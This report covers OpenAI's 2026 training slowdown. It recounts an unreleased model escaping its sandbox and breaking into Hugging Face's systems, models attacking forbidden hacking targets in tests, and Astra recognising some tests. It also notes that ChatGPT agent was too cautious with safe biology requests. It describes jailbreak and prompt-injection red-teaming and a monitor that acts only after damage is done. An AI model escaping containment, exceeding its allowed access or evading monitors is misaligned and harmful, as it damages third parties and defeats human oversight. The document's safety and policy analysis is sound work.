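Two events led OpenAI to slow down in the summer of 2026, and accounts often conflate them. First, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a different model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

The best-known measure, a two-week pause in training, followed the first event. It halted reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The pause covered some of Astra's training, although Astra had played no part in the break-in.

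| Step | What prompted it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Stop running leading models on research computers if they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face | OpenAI let work resume task by task |
| Pause reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Hugging Face | Ended after two weeks |
| Pause Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | Critical assessment | Resumed as teams moved it to secure systems |
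| Monitor all use of Astra with tools, beyond training and tests | Critical assessment | OpenAI added similar monitoring for customers |
| Hold back the largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI cited both | Restarted on 28 August |

OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it would delay the largest run until it had more evidence from smaller ones about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. It restarted the run ten days later, after setting new safety and security requirements, but on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

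OpenAI's public explanations differed in emphasis. On 18 August, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had called the new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On 1 September, Fortune (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that Astra was some weeks late "because everything was paused after Hugging Face" and because the company had then taken extra time over safety. TIME's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also linked the slowdown to a model that had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The statements are compatible if the break-in caused the pause and the Critical assessment made the later rules stricter.

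OpenAI's framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI stopped only the Astra work that did not meet the new rules. This was arguably consistent with the framework, because on 7 August OpenAI had not yet found that Astra was Critical and was already specifying the safeguards. Under a stricter reading, OpenAI would have had to stop all work on Astra until the rules were complete.

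The decision was also largely voluntary. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had chosen to tell the administration about the delay. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it weakened that promise in February 2026.

The break-in complicates the comparison with biology because it led OpenAI to begin securing its research systems before it learned how capable Astra was. Without the break-in, OpenAI might have stopped more work for longer after the Critical assessment. Even so, on 18 August a "significant number" of Astra tasks were waiting for OpenAI to move them to secure systems. A public or private forecast a few months earlier would have given OpenAI a reason to build those systems sooner.

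The break-in also exposed a weakness in how developers use forecasts. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that, judging from later tests, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. The company had prepared for misuse by customers but had not applied the same protection to a model it was testing internally. Its rules for High capability encouraged this by requiring full safeguards before release but only appropriate security during development.

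### Were Astra's safeguards ready?

OpenAI decided that its safeguards reduced the risk enough, and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first assessment. At first it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. It planned to follow this with Daybreak Blue, a wider programme for defenders.

The safeguards had improved. Without the other layers of protection, the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan, a security company, tested whether hidden instructions in websites or files could make the model act against its user. Attackers given 15 attempts per scenario succeeded an estimated 8.5 per cent of the time, compared with 27.0 per cent for Sol.

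Four private firms looked for jailbreaks that would unlock forbidden help and still leave Astra skilled enough for that help to be useful. According to the model's system card, OpenAI learned of none that met both conditions. The firms could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt, which made their search a harder test of the safeguards than an ordinary user's would be. But OpenAI's own automated attackers found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company had to add further protections. Those attackers had access to Astra's private reasoning and the safeguard rules, and one part of their search used about 200,000 GPU-hours, or 23 years on a single chip. The firms' result therefore shows that jailbreaks had become hard for outsiders to find, though some may have remained.

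OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour behind the break-in by giving models extremely hard hacking problems with an easier but forbidden target nearby. Sol attacked the forbidden target in about 55 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI acknowledged that tests with two planted targets provide little evidence about other situations. Astra could also recognise some tests, which weakens the evidence further.

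The remaining safeguards also had limits. The new monitor for unauthorised actions runs alongside the model, so it can stop a task only after something has gone wrong. SecureBio found that the protected version of Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the biology requests it should have refused, up from 66.2 per cent for Sol, but it still failed to refuse about one in six.

By late September, OpenAI was holding back models without any forecast or new threshold. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI was worried about unauthorised behaviour. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any leading reinforcement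 learning run. That would make safety work a routine part of training and less dependent on someone predicting a threshold in time.

### Publicity, regulation and legal cover

Some critics think AI companies warn about their own products to promote them. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that frightening claims about AI help to sell it by making it sound powerful. A forecast that a coming model may be able to help build a weapon fits that description.

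Others suspect companies of wanting rules that hurt their competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit itself. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation a month later and said that open models were the target. Both were responding to Anthropic's general warnings about AI, not to a threshold forecast. The suspicion still applies to such forecasts, because a law based on large companies' existing thresholds and safeguards would cost those companies less than it would cost a newcomer.

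OpenAI openly wants influence. In its policy proposals, it promises to develop industry standards with other leading developers, "with or without government support", and to campaign for international agreement on when development should slow or stop. The proposals alone don't show whether it wants this because it believes its own warnings or because it would like to write the rules.

The timing of OpenAI's decisions is weak evidence of why it made them. TechSpot noted that little more than a week before OpenAI announced its slowdown, Senator Bernie Sanders had warned AI companies that the Senate would act if they did not slow down themselves. But OpenAI had already announced on 7 August that it was pausing some Astra work, so the threat probably does not explain its first steps. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, but its researchers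 had raised specific concerns about the model.

A company could also cite its published warning in court as proof that it had taken a risk seriously. But the same warning would prove that the company had foreseen the harm, so whether it helped would depend on what the company did next. This gives a developer that has made a forecast some reason to follow it with real safeguards.

The main reply to all these suspicions is that the precautions were burdensome. OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and monitoring uses a good deal of computing power. The precautions also hindered customers with legitimate requests. The 16 biology testers' submissions in 2025 included 25 cases in which ChatGPT agent had been too cautious about safe requests. To decide what to fix first, defenders show how a flaw could be exploited. Astra completed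 only 2.4 per cent of tasks asking for this without special access, but 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue.

These costs make it unlikely that OpenAI issued the warning only for publicity, since it could have done so and skipped the rest. They are weaker evidence against a wish to shape regulation, because a large company might accept some expense now for favourable rules later. OpenAI has not published a figure for the delays, and it would have had to bear many of the costs after the Hugging Face break-in whatever it had said about Astra.

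### The European duty to estimate dates

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the newsletter Transformer, quoted by Semafor, wrote that humanity was "relying on the good graces of AI companies". Forecasting has since become slightly less optional in Europe. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models.

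Companies that sign the chapter agree to define risk tiers based on what a model can do. They must estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and can draw on surveys or forecasts made with other developers. Companies must justify the estimate and explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

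OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The Code calls for more detail than developers have usually given in public. Their 2025 warnings rarely included exact dates or numerical probabilities.

Outsiders may not see these estimates, however. Signatories give their full framework to the EU's AI Office, but they have to publish only a summary, and only as far as the public needs it to assess or reduce the risks. A company can therefore meet the duty without announcing a date. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit the Code and California's law. The definitions in this framework can differ from those in the Preparedness Framework, so an estimate made under it would not automatically be a forecast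 about High or Critical.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds and decide whether a model has reached them, but they do not have to estimate when a future model will. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, so a company that made up an alarming forecast for publicity could be breaking it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents promptly, but not to predict when their models will reach thresholds.
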